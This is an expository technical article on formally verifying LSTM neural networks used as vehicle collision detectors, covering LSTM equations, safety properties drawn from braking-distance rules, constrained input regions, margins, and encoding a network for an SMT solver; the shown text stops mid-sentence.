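# Formal verification of LSTM networks for collision detection

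## LSTM networks and what it means to verify one

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a requirement under every condition in a stated range. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces it to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small program for computing factorials always stops with the right answer. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from each item to the next, so it is well suited to predicting collisions from a series of measurements.

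Suppose a detector in a car receives the gap to the car in front and the speeds of both cars every half second, and outputs whether a collision threatens. The latest reading is a gap of 30 metres, with the rear car at 25 metres per second and the front car at 22. If both keep their speed, they collide in ten seconds. But if the front car was travelling at 28 metres per second a second ago and 25 half a second ago, it is braking at 6 metres per second squared. If it keeps braking at that rate and the rear car keeps its speed, they collide in 2.7 seconds. A network that receives only the latest three numbers must give the same output in both situations. An LSTM can give different outputs because its memory retains some information about the earlier speeds.

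Developers normally judge such a detector by its accuracy on a test set of recorded sequences kept out of training. That accuracy describes only those sequences. Four successive readings of three quantities make twelve numbers. If each number could take only a hundred values, there would be 10²⁴ possible sequences, and a test set of a million would cover one in 10¹⁸ of them. A network can classify the whole test set correctly and still fail on a sequence that lies between two of the tested ones. Recordings also contain few near-collisions, where the detector matters most, because ordinary traffic rarely produces them.

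Statistics can extend the claim slightly. Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, trained a five-cell LSTM to imitate a chemical plant that neutralises acid. They worried that the network might produce meaningless or physically impossible outputs on inputs its limited training set didn't cover, so they ran it on random input sequences and recorded how far its output strayed. By the formula they use, 2,964 random sequences are enough to say with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that a new random sequence has at most a 1% chance of pushing the output past the recorded bound. That is a respectable guarantee for a chemical plant model, but it holds only if the inputs in operation follow the same distribution as the samples. It also allows up to one sequence in a hundred to exceed the bound, without identifying which, whereas a proof would rule out such exceptions.

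### The LSTM cell

An ordinary feedforward network computes its output from the present input alone. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds constants (the biases) and passes each result through a fixed function, the activation function. Training sets the weights and biases. A recurrent network does the same but also feeds some of its results back in at the next time step. The LSTM, whose first version Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, is a recurrent network in which gates regulate what the memory keeps, takes in and gives out. At time step $t$ it computes:

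$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input vector at step $t$, which for the car holds its three measurements. The matrices $W$ hold the weights on the new input, the matrices $U$ hold the weights on the previous output, and the vectors $b$ hold the biases. $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and tanh is a similar curve that rises from −1 to 1. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

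The first three lines are the input gate $i_t$, the forget gate $f_t$ and the output gate $o_t$. Since the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, each gate acts as a dimmer on whatever it multiplies. The candidate value $g_t$ is the new content on offer. The cell state $c_t$ is the memory proper: the old memory scaled by the forget gate, plus the candidate scaled by the input gate. The hidden state $h_t$ is what the cell gives out, a squashed copy of the memory scaled by the output gate. The network passes both vectors to the next step. At the end a last layer turns the hidden state into the detector's verdict, usually by weighted sums that give one score for "safe" and one for "unsafe". (Names vary in the literature. Bonassi and colleagues use "hidden state" for the memory and "cell state" for the gated output, the reverse of the usual convention.)

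The output gate lies between 0 and 1 and the tanh between −1 and 1, so every entry of $h_t$ lies strictly between −1 and 1 for any weights and any input sequence. This is a valid proof about all inputs, but the bound is too weak to be of much use.

A cell with a single unit is small enough to work through by hand. Let it have one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and the following parts:

$$i = \sigma(2 - 4x), \quad g = \tanh(2x), \quad f = \sigma(2) = 0.881, \quad o = \sigma(1) = 0.731, \quad c_0 = 0$$

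For simplicity, this cell omits the feedback from $h$ and uses constant forget and output gates. In a trained LSTM, all three gates and the candidate depend on the new input and the previous hidden state. The simplified cell keeps only the memory and the multiplication of a gate by a candidate.

For a first input of $x = 0.4$, the input gate is $\sigma(0.4) = 0.599$ and the candidate is $\tanh(0.8) = 0.664$. The old memory is zero, so the new cell state is $0.599 \times 0.664 = 0.398$. The hidden state is $0.731 \times \tanh(0.398) = 0.276$. If the second input is also 0.4, the gate and candidate have the same values, but the cell keeps 0.881 of its old memory. The cell state therefore rises to $0.881 \times 0.398 + 0.398 = 0.748$ and the hidden state to 0.463. The same measurement produces a different output because the cell has kept some memory of the first input.

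### The verification question

For most tasks, nobody can prove that a network is correct in general, because nobody can write down what "correct" means. Albarghouthi gives the example of recognising cats, which people leave to neural networks because no formula captures it. But people can specify particular things that a network should always or never do. A safety property states that a specified bad output or state never occurs for any allowed input. Albarghouthi also mentions a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, which should turn its own aircraft right whenever an intruder approaches from the left. For the detector in the car, the bad output would be no warning when the gap is already too short to brake in.

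The verification question then has a fixed form:

$$\text{for all } (x_1, \dots, x_T) \in X: \quad \varphi\big(x_1, \dots, x_T,\; N(x_1, \dots, x_T)\big)$$

This means that for every input sequence in the region $X$, the sequence and the output of the network $N$ together satisfy the property $\varphi$. The input region $X$ is the set of sequences that the claim covers. It is usually infinite and may include sequences unlike any in the training data. The horizon $T$ is the number of time steps that the claim covers.

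Verifiers commonly check a property $\varphi$ by searching for a violation of it. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, define a query as asking whether any input satisfies the specified conditions on input and output. If those conditions describe a violation of $\varphi$, the answer "unsatisfiable" proves that no violation exists in the region. The answer "satisfiable" comes with a counterexample, an input sequence on which the property fails, which anyone can check by running it through the network.

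The one-unit cell can illustrate both a proof and a counterexample. The claim that $h$ stays below 0.5 for all inputs between 0 and 1 is true over two steps but false over three. The product of gate and candidate never exceeds 0.398 on that range (it peaks near $x = 0.41$), so after two steps the cell state is at most $0.881 \times 0.398 + 0.398 = 0.749$, and the hidden state is at most $0.731 \times \tanh(0.749) = 0.464$. This bound covers infinitely many input pairs. Over three steps, the sequence 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 is a counterexample, with $h = 0.573$ at the end. The claim must therefore specify its horizon, because a proof for two steps is not evidence that the bound holds at the third.

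The question can also be stated in terms of the reachable set, which contains all the states or outputs that the network can produce from the input region. For the example cell after one step, the reachable set of $h$ is the interval from 0 to 0.276. Bonassi and colleagues describe the usual practice in safety verification as showing that the reachable set lies entirely within a set of safe outputs. Nobody can compute the reachable set of a real LSTM exactly, so many verifiers compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the reachable set and may contain more. If the over-approximation is safe, the reachable set is too, but if it includes unsafe outputs, the result is inconclusive because the network may never produce them.

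That is how a third answer, "unknown", arises. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their LSTM cell has one input between −1.2 and 1.2 and two outputs, and the second output should always be larger. Their first calculation showed only that the second output minus the first is at least −0.11. The property could still hold, because the true minimum might be positive. When they refined the approximation, the bound rose above zero, which proved the property. "Unknown" therefore reflects the verifier's effort or precision, and it can also mean that the computer ran out of time or memory.

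A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches a proof or a genuine counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound. But it is the one quality a safety argument cannot do without, because a "proved" from an unsound verifier gives no more assurance than a good test score. Albarghouthi divides verification methods by completeness. The first group turns the network into a system of constraints and solves it, which the literature also calls complete verification. The second pushes whole sets of inputs through the network, which is also called approximate verification. These labels do not fit all networks equally well, and a constraint solver for LSTMs is not necessarily complete. Isac and colleagues use the terms slightly differently. Their sound algorithm must also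 never report a false violation, and their complete algorithm is one that always terminates. An algorithm that is both in their sense is complete in the sense given above.

Most verification methods are designed for networks without feedback. Unrolling produces such a network by copying the recurrent network once per time step and feeding the memory output of each copy into the next as an ordinary input. The resulting deeper network computes exactly the same function. Albarghouthi points out that this is possible because a recurrent network runs for exactly as many rounds as the sequence has items, whereas the number of rounds in an ordinary program's loop may depend on its data in a complicated way. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) accordingly includes a bound on the number of steps in every query.

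### Why LSTMs are harder than feedforward ReLU networks

Much of the early work on neural network verification concerned feedforward networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their activation function. ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a verifier can treat each unit as two linear cases. Once the verifier has fixed the case for every unit, the whole network is a linear function that standard methods handle easily. A network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of cases. The verification problem is NP-complete, and every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. But the number of combinations is finite, so a search through all of them will eventually finish.

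Memory adds no new kind of difficulty as long as the network is piecewise linear. Jacoby and colleagues illustrate this with a toy recurrent network in which a ReLU unit adds each new input to its stored value. If every input lies between −3 and 3, the output cannot reach 16 within five steps, because it grows by at most 3 per step and so cannot exceed 15.

Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, split the ranges of activation functions into smaller parts. This makes the linear bounds exact for ReLU but only tighter for sigmoid and tanh, which have no straight pieces. It is unknown whether any algorithm could always settle the verification question for networks with sigmoid and tanh. Isac and colleagues proved that, for a set of activation functions that includes these two, this is equivalent to a problem the logician Alfred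 Tarski posed in the 1950s, which asks whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers in terms of addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. An LSTM over a fixed horizon, including its products, can be described in the same terms, so a positive answer to Tarski's question would cover it too. As of 2023, Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm that is certain to terminate with a correct answer on networks with smooth activations.

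Undecidability rules out a guarantee of an answer in every case, but many individual cases can still be solved. *Verisig* (2018), a method for verifying systems with neural network controllers, relies on the fact that the problem becomes decidable if one accepts a small error by loosening every constraint by a small fixed amount. This error affects the negative answers, because a violation of the loosened constraints may not be a violation of the original ones.

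The LSTM's multiplications create a separate difficulty. A feedforward network multiplies varying quantities only by constant weights. In an LSTM, each unit multiplies varying quantities by each other three times per step: forget gate by old memory, input gate by candidate, and output gate by squashed memory. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, call this coupling "cross-nonlinearity". In the example cell, as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the input gate falls and the candidate rises, so each is easy to bound from its values at the end points. Their product, however, rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to about 0.398 near $x = 0.41$, then falls to 0.115 at $x = 1$. Checking only the end points would therefore put the maximum at 0.115, far below the actual peak.

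The product of two quantities that vary independently is a surface rather than a curve, so a verifier that uses linear bounds must fit one plane above it and another below. Ryou and colleagues note that the surfaces in an LSTM are neither convex nor concave, and that no closed formula gives the best planes. Finding the lower plane for a sigmoid times a tanh means solving an optimisation problem in six variables. By contrast, the best bounding lines for a ReLU, a sigmoid or a tanh on its own do have formulas.

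All of this repeats at every time step. Jacoby and colleagues calculate that unrolling a network with $n$ memory units over $t$ steps adds $(t-1) \times n$ new nodes, and they mention applications with hundreds of steps. The worst-case verification effort grows exponentially with the number of nodes. The input region also grows, because each step adds its own measurements. Verifiers that use over-approximations avoid the worst of this growth, but the approximation error from each step carries over to the next.

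The first exact verifiers for recurrent networks handled only ReLU units. In 2019, Akintunde and colleagues unrolled the network and gave the result to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, in which all constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Sigmoid and tanh cannot be expressed exactly in that form. Jacoby and colleagues avoided unrolling, but their method covered only plain recurrent networks without gates, and they left LSTMs to future work. Methods that compute bounds instead of exact results were applied to LSTMs earlier. Ko and colleagues published certified bounds for LSTMs in 2019, and Ryou and colleagues published tighter ones a year later.

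Those two methods, however, certify only local robustness, which is narrower than what the detector requires. Local robustness means that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the network's classification of a given recording. A set of such certificates covers a small neighbourhood around each recording but guarantees nothing about the inputs between neighbourhoods, including near-collisions that nobody recorded. In *Verification of LSTM Neural Networks with Non-linear Activation Functions*, Moradkhani, Fibich and Fränzle (2023) addressed the broader problem of verifying safety properties for LSTMs, using iSAT, a solver that accepts sigmoid, tanh and products directly as constraints.

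## Writing the safety property, including for inputs the training data lack

A verifier answers exactly the question that someone has written down, so the wording of the property decides what a proof is worth. For a collision detector there are two main ways to write it. One is local robustness, which for a recorded sequence $\hat{x}$ and a detector $N$ reads:

$$\text{for all } x \text{ with } |x_i - \hat{x}_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i: \quad N(x) = N(\hat{x})$$

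A functional property describes the physical situation instead. For example, the detector must warn whenever the gap is too short for the rear car to stop in time.

Local robustness is attractive because it can be specified without knowing the correct output. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) suggests it for handwriting recognition, where every image close to a given 3 should also be classified as a 3. It is a poor safety property for collision detection because it doesn't compare the output with the correct answer, which can be worked out from the physics of braking. A detector that never warns is perfectly robust, since its output never changes.

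Robustness can even require the wrong answer. Suppose that, at certain speeds, the detector should warn when the gap is below 37.5 metres. If it correctly stays silent on a recording with a gap of 38 metres, robustness to changes of one metre requires it to stay silent at 37.2 metres too, where it should warn. Such conflicts arise only near the boundary between safe and unsafe, but those are the cases a collision detector is most needed for.

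Ehlers's collision experiment gives an idea of how little local proofs cover. A feedforward network predicted whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide. Its inputs were the relative position of the vehicles in two directions and the second vehicle's speed and starting direction, which all ranged from 0 to 1, and the turning rate of each vehicle, which ranged from −1 to 1. Ehlers used a simulation to label 3,000 randomly generated cases, and 86 of 100 training attempts produced a network that classified every case correctly. For each of the first 100 cases, Ehlers then searched for the largest $\varepsilon$, up to 0.05, for which changing the six inputs by at most $\varepsilon$ could not alter the network's answer. Halving the search interval five times for each case produced 500 verification problems. Two general-purpose solvers, Gurobi and Yices, were too slow on these problems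 for practical use. Both became much faster with the linear bounds computed by Ehlers's own solver, Planet, and Gurobi was then slightly faster than Planet on most problems.

This was a useful benchmark for solvers, but it is weak evidence about collisions. Even if all 100 cases had passed at the maximum $\varepsilon$, the certified neighbourhoods would have filled at most one part in 40,000 of the input space. The simulation could have computed the right answer for any input outside them, but none of the 500 problems tested whether the network agreed with it there. Ehlers may have left this out because Planet accepts only linear constraints on inputs and outputs, and the condition for two vehicles on curved paths to meet is not linear.

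A functional property does not depend on the recordings, so it specifies the required output even for speeds that no recorded car reached. However, someone has to write the rule correctly.

### A braking rule from the Vienna Convention

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to avoid hitting it if it suddenly slows down or stops, but it does not specify a distance. Moradkhani and colleagues turned this requirement into a formula for their highway detector.

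Let $d$ be the gap between the cars, $v_{ego}$ the speed of the rear car (the "ego" vehicle, which carries the detector) and $v_{lead}$ the speed of the car in front. Both cars start to brake at the same moment with the same deceleration $a$. After $t$ seconds they touch if

$$v_{ego}\,t - \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 = d + v_{lead}\,t - \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

The braking terms cancel, which leaves $t = d/(v_{ego} - v_{lead})$. This moment matters only if the rear car is still moving, and the rear car stops after $v_{ego}/a$ seconds. Putting the two together gives the braking rule:

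$$\text{brake if} \quad 0 \le d \cdot a \le v_{ego}\,(v_{ego} - v_{lead})$$

For a rear car at 30 metres per second, a front car at 20 and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the right-hand side is 300, so the rule requires braking at any gap up to 37.5 metres. The detector's safety property is that, for every sequence in the input region whose last reading satisfies the braking rule, the score for "unsafe" exceeds the score for "safe".

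The rule multiplies one speed by another, so solvers limited to linear constraints, such as Planet, cannot handle it as written, but iSAT can.

Comparing stopping distances is a simple check on the formula. The rear car needs $30^2/(2 \times 8) = 56.25$ metres to stop, and the front car needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres. The rear car avoids a collision if the gap exceeds the difference, 31.25 metres. The braking rule gives a gap 6.25 metres longer than this.

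The extra distance comes from a flaw in the derivation. The front car stops after 2.5 seconds and the rear car after 3.75, but the expression for the front car's travel, $v_{lead}\,t - \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, decreases after that car has stopped. The front car's calculated position therefore moves backwards by 6.25 metres during the last 1.25 seconds. In general the excess is $(v_{ego} - v_{lead})^2/(2a)$, which is largest when the front car is stationary. In that case, the rule requires a rear car travelling at 30 metres per second to brake at 112.5 metres, twice the true stopping distance.

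This mistake makes the braking rule more cautious. The rule calls for braking whenever the comparison of stopping distances shows a collision, so a detector that satisfies the property with this rule also satisfies it with the correct distance. But the mistake also leads to false alarms. Moradkhani and colleagues used the same formula to label their training examples, so they trained the network to warn of a standing car from twice as far away as the assumptions about braking require.

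### The machine-checked rule, and what reaction time adds

Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff had already derived the distance without this flaw in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*. They used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, so readers need only trust the assumptions and the definition of a collision. In their model, each car follows the parabola until it stops and then remains there. The cars may also brake at different rates, $a_{ego}$ and $a_{lead}$.

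If the gap exceeds the rear car's whole stopping distance, no collision is possible, because the rear car halts before it reaches the place where the front car is now. For shorter gaps the safe distance is usually the difference between the two stopping distances:

$$\frac{v_{ego}^2}{2a_{ego}} - \frac{v_{lead}^2}{2a_{lead}}$$

There is an exception, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the front car has poor brakes and manages only 4 metres per second squared, with the speeds as before. It now needs 50 metres to stop and the rear car needs 56.25, so a gap of 10 metres looks sufficient. But the rear car begins 10 metres per second faster, and it runs into the front car after about 1.4 seconds, while both are still moving. When the rear car is faster, brakes harder and would stop first, the required gap is instead

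$$\frac{(v_{ego} - v_{lead})^2}{2\,(a_{ego} - a_{lead})}$$

which is 12.5 metres here. Rizaldi and colleagues proved that a checker built from these formulas answers "safe" exactly when no collision occurs in their model.

They ran the checker on 3.9 million data points from recorded traffic on a highway in Los Angeles, estimating each vehicle's maximum deceleration from typical tyre friction. It found a safe distance in 99.74% of them. A detector that never warned would therefore have matched the checker on 99.74% of the data points, and it would also have passed every test of local robustness. Only about 10,000 data points were unsafe, and they can hardly represent all the ways two cars can come too close.

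The model has no reaction time because an automated vehicle can respond almost instantly, but a human driver who hears a warning cannot. The current version of the proof files, *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi and Immler, 2026), also covers a rear car that keeps its speed for a time $\delta$ before it brakes. In the example, this adds $v_{ego}\,\delta$ to the distance, so one second of reaction time adds 30 metres, almost as much as the whole distance without it. A detector that takes a reading every half second can add further delay, since danger may begin just after a reading.

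Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, use a more cautious rule, the RSS distance (for "responsibility-sensitive safety", a framework for automated driving). It supposes that the rear car may go on accelerating during its reaction time $\rho$ and then brakes only at a comfortable rate $b_{min}$, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{max}$:

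$$v_{ego}\,\rho + \frac{a_{max}\,\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_{ego} + a_{max}\,\rho)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_{lead}^2}{2b_{max}}$$

They set $\rho$ to 0.6 seconds, the acceleration $a_{max}$ to 5 metres per second squared, and the two braking rates to 6 and 8 metres per second squared. They chose 6 so that the result would roughly match a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour. For two cars at 100 kilometres per hour, the formula gives 48 metres.

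The rules differ a good deal on the same situation:

| Rule | Assumptions | Gap needed at 30 and 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and colleagues | both brake at 8 m/s², no reaction time, stopped cars stay put | 31.25 m |
| Moradkhani and colleagues | the same, but the stopped front car rolls back | 37.5 m |
| Rizaldi and Immler | both brake at 8 m/s², one second of reaction time | 61.25 m |
| Reimann and colleagues | 0.6 s of reaction time, rear car brakes at 6 m/s², front car at 8 | 84.65 m |

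They differ even more when the speeds are equal. With two cars at 30 metres per second, the rule of Moradkhani and colleagues requires no gap, because cars that brake identically from the same speed never get closer. The RSS distance is 53.4 metres. A detector that gives no warning when one car follows a metre behind another at the same motorway speed therefore satisfies the braking property. If the property also forbids warnings where the rule does not require braking, warning the tailgating driver counts as an error. A proof would not reveal any of this because it takes the rule as given, so anyone relying on the proof has to read the rule and judge whether it is safe to drive by.

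The formulas need the distance from the front of the following car to the back of the car ahead, but recordings often give only a single point for each vehicle. Reimann and colleagues track the front of each car, so they add the length of the car ahead to the safe distance. Without this correction, every gap would appear several metres longer than it is.

### Choosing the input region

The braking rule concerns only the latest reading, but an LSTM's output depends on the whole sequence, so the property needs an input region that specifies which earlier readings are allowed. The simplest region is a box, which gives each number its own range. For a detector that receives the gap and both speeds every half second, the box might allow any gap from 0 to 100 metres and any speed from 0 to 40 metres per second at every step. Moradkhani and colleagues give each input a lower and an upper bound,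 and they describe no constraint that links one time step to the next.

A box contains many sequences that no pair of cars could produce. The two sequences below both lie in the box and end with the same reading. The rear car travels at 30 metres per second throughout both.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible: gap (m) | 40 | 38 | 34 |
| Possible: front car's speed (m/s) | 28 | 24 | 20 |
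| Impossible: gap (m) | 40 | 5 | 34 |
| Impossible: front car's speed (m/s) | 28 | 0 | 20 |

In the possible sequence, the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the gap closes accordingly. In the impossible one, the front car stops within half a second and is back at 20 metres per second half a second later, while the gap collapses and reopens. The last reading satisfies the braking rule in both cases, since 34 is less than 37.5, so the detector must warn in both. If it warns only in the possible case, the verifier will report the other as a counterexample. This counterexample is not spurious, because the network does fail on that sequence, but it is irrelevant to car design.

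Constraints that link successive steps exclude such sequences. With half a second between readings, a maximum deceleration of 8 and a maximum acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, each car's speed must satisfy

$$-4 \le v_{t+1} - v_t \le 2.5$$

and, if each car's acceleration is constant between readings, the gap must satisfy

$$d_{t+1} = d_t + 0.5\left(\frac{v_{lead,t} + v_{lead,t+1}}{2} - \frac{v_{ego,t} + v_{ego,t+1}}{2}\right)$$

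These constraints are linear, so almost any solver can handle them. They also shrink the region to fewer than one in ten million of the three-step sequences in the box, even with a tolerance of half a metre on the gap.

Each constraint is also an assumption about the world, and some of the sequences the constraints exclude can really happen. If the front car hits a stationary lorry, it can lose 20 metres per second in far less than half a second. If a third car cuts in, the gap may jump from 60 metres to 15 between readings because the detector is now measuring a different vehicle. If the front car changes lane, the detector may start measuring a much slower vehicle that the front car had been hiding. Reimann and colleagues list four kinds of dangerous behaviour by other vehicles from the international standard ISO 34502: cutting in, cutting out, driving too fast behind and driving too slowly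 in front. The equation for the gap excludes the first two entirely, so a proof that relies on it does not cover them. Measurement errors also violate the equation, so it needs a tolerance at least as large as the sensors' error.

The evidence that linked constraints help a verifier comes from image recognition. Ehlers took a handwritten 3 and tested whether noise could make a network read it as a 4. When each pixel away from the border could change independently by up to 8%, Planet proved in under two minutes that this was impossible. With a limit of 12%, it found no answer within four hours. Ehlers then removed the limit on each pixel's noise but limited the difference in noise between neighbouring pixels to 5%, to imitate a stain on scanned paper. Planet proved the property for this region in nine minutes, although many pixels could now change by far more than 12%. This is a single image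 and a feedforward network, so it does not show that the same would happen with an LSTM, though readings half a second apart are linked at least as closely as neighbouring pixels.

An engineer can sensibly try the box first, because a proof over the box needs no assumptions about motion and also covers faulty sensor readings. If the verifier returns an impossible sequence, the engineer can add a constraint that excludes it and record the assumption. The engineer can also define a separate region for cut-ins, in which the gap may jump once.

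Constraints can also be too strict. If they contradict each other, or leave no sequence in which braking is due, no violation can exist and the verifier reports the property as proved whatever the network does. Reimann and colleagues had a related problem when they searched traffic recordings for dangerous episodes. Most of their early formulas were trivially true for recordings that began with the cars already too close, so they had to add the condition that the situation starts out safe. For a detector, the remedy is to have the solver first search the region for a sequence in which the rule requires braking. If there is none, the property needs rewriting.

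### Why the property needs a margin

Even if the rule and the region are both right, a trained network will almost certainly violate the property. The rule switches from "no braking" to "braking" on an exact surface, $d \cdot a = v_{ego}(v_{ego} - v_{lead})$, whereas the network switches wherever its two scores are equal. Training uses a finite number of examples to bring the network's surface close to the rule's. Infinitely many surfaces separate the same examples, and nothing in the training favors the one that coincides with the rule. As Moradkhani and colleagues remark, training does not bring the error to zero even on the examples, and nobody can predict what the network does between them.

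Any difference between the two surfaces leaves a strip where the rule and the network disagree. If the rule switches at 37.5 metres and the network at 37.2, a gap of 37.3 metres is a counterexample. A test set would probably miss that strip, but a verifier can find it and correctly report "property violated". That result is nearly useless, because 30 centimetres make no practical difference and the verifier would report the same thing for a network that was wrong by 30 metres.

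The remedy is to leave a band around the boundary in which either answer is acceptable. With a safe distance $D$ that depends on the speeds and a margin $m$, the property becomes:

$$d \le D - m \;\Rightarrow\; \text{warning}, \qquad d \ge D + m \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no warning}$$

Ehlers used such a band in the training data rather than in the property. The simulation surrounded each vehicle with a safety margin, and Ehlers discarded the cases in which the margins overlapped but the vehicles did not collide, calling them "don't care" cases. The network could then place its boundary anywhere in the band without contradicting a label, which probably helps explain why so many training runs reached perfect accuracy.

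The margin for a safety property should be asymmetrical, because a missed warning is worse than a false one. Developers can train the network to warn at $D + m$ and then prove that it always warns at $D$. Moradkhani and colleagues used the same formula for training and proof, which left no margin. Using their formula for the labels and the true stopping distances for the proof would leave a margin of 6.25 metres in the example, but that margin disappears as the speeds become equal. At 30 and 28 metres per second, the two distances are 7.5 and 7.25 metres, so the network would have to place its boundary within a gap of 25 centimetres. A fixed margin, or one proportional to speed, is safer.

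The margin must also allow for measurement errors, because the property concerns the measured gap whereas a collision depends on the real one. If the sensors may be wrong by half a metre in the gap and by 0.2 metres per second in each speed, then in the worst case the rear car is travelling at 30.2 metres per second and the front car at 19.8, which raises the required distance from 31.25 to 32.5 metres. The real gap may also be half a metre shorter than the measured one, so the detector should warn at any measured gap up to 33 metres. Rizaldi and colleagues built a version of their checker that takes a range for each measurement instead of a single number. It could confirm a safe distance in 99.05% of the data points with an uncertainty of 1/128, but in only 90.92% with an uncertainty of 1/8. The remaining cases were not necessarily dangerous, since this version can fail to confirm a distance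 that is safe.

A margin in time serves a similar purpose. Reimann and colleagues count a situation as dangerous only if the distance has stayed too short for a minimum period; they tried zero and 0.6 seconds. They express this in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. (Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, covers specification languages for networks, including recurrent ones.) The equivalent for the detector would be to require a warning once two successive readings have satisfied the braking rule. This allows the detector to warn one step late, so the safe distance has to include the distance travelled during the delay, which at 30 metres per second is 15 metres for every half second.

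### Could the rule replace the network?

One objection to verifying the network is that engineers with a rule precise enough to verify it against could install the rule instead. The objection is strong for highway driving, where the checker of Rizaldi and colleagues needs only positions, speeds and braking rates. It processed 3.9 million data points in 169 seconds on an ordinary laptop processor, or about 43 microseconds each, and it comes with a machine-checked proof. A network trained to reproduce such a rule can at best equal it. Engineers could also run the two side by side and issue a warning whenever either one detects danger, so that every dangerous gap would trigger a warning whatever the network did.

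A network can use information that the braking rule leaves out. The detector of Moradkhani and colleagues, for example, also receives the vehicles' acceleration and lane. In the earlier example, the gap is 30 metres, the rear car is travelling at 25 metres per second and the front car at 22. At these speeds, the rule requires braking only when the gap is below about 9.4 metres. But if the front car has been braking hard for the past second, a driver would want a warning now, and an LSTM can learn to use the earlier readings to give one.

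Whether the network may warn earlier than the rule depends on how the property is written. If the network must agree with the rule everywhere, every early warning is a violation, and a perfect proof would show that the network reproduces a one-line formula with more computation. If it only has to warn whenever the rule calls for braking, it can add its own warnings, but a detector that warns all the time also satisfies the property. Using the band avoids both problems. At 30 and 20 metres per second, for example, the property could require a warning below 31.25 metres, forbid one above the RSS distance of 84.65 metres, and let the detector use what else it has learned in between. The proof then covers the cases where physics determines the answer, and ordinary testing has to show whether the network's decisions within the band are useful.

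This reply works best when the network receives the quantities in the rule and some others. If it received only camera images, the rule could not replace it, but nobody could write the property from the rule either, because no formula gives the gap in terms of pixels. Satellite operators have a different problem. They judge a close approach by an estimated collision risk that depends on many uncertain measurements, and no formula as short as the braking rule gives the right answer.

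## Turning the trained network into constraints for a solver

The braking rule and the input region are already equations and inequalities. If an engineer writes the trained detector in the same form, they can give all three to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints has a solution. The engineer also adds the negation of the safety property, so any solution the solver finds is an input sequence on which the detector fails.

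This method is standard for feedforward ReLU networks. *MUC-G4* (2025), for example, introduces one variable for each neuron's input and another for its output, bounds the network's inputs and adds the negated property. Most SMT solvers can handle the resulting constraints, but sigmoid and tanh are harder because both contain the exponential function. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025), which applies an SMT-based tool to graph neural networks, treats the sigmoid as usable only when approximated. The solver iSAT accepts exponentials directly. Moradkhani and Fränzle (2021) used it on feedforward networks with activation functions other than ReLU, and Moradkhani and colleagues extended the approach to LSTMs in 2023.

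### From weights to equations

The first step is to export the weights and biases from the training software. They are fixed after training, so they enter the constraints as constants. The export is clerical, but it is easy to get the gate order wrong. PyTorch, a common training library, stores the gates in the order input, forget, candidate, output, whereas the exchange format ONNX uses input, output, forget, candidate. Mixing up the two orders produces a valid LSTM that differs from the trained one.

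Scaling causes a similar problem because developers usually rescale measurements before training, while the property is in metres and metres per second. The constraints must therefore include the conversion. *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022) describes an image experiment in which a perturbation of 0.01 on the network's scale equals 2.55 on the original scale of grey levels from 0 to 255.

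Next, the engineer declares a variable for every quantity in the network, with a lower and an upper bound. The gates lie between 0 and 1, and the candidates and hidden states between −1 and 1. Each step adds at most 1 to the size of the cell state, so if it starts at zero, it lies between $-T$ and $T$ after $T$ steps. Bounds that are too narrow can lead to a false proof. In the one-unit cell from the first section, the inputs 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 raise the cell state to 1.056 and the hidden state to 0.573. If the engineer bounds the cell state between −1 and 1, the solver excludes this sequence, and the hidden state cannot exceed 0.557. The solver then wrongly reports that the hidden state stays below 0.56 over three steps.

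Then come the equations. iSAT has no division, so Grundt and colleagues multiply out the definition of the sigmoid. If $z$ is the weighted sum that enters the input gate, the constraint is

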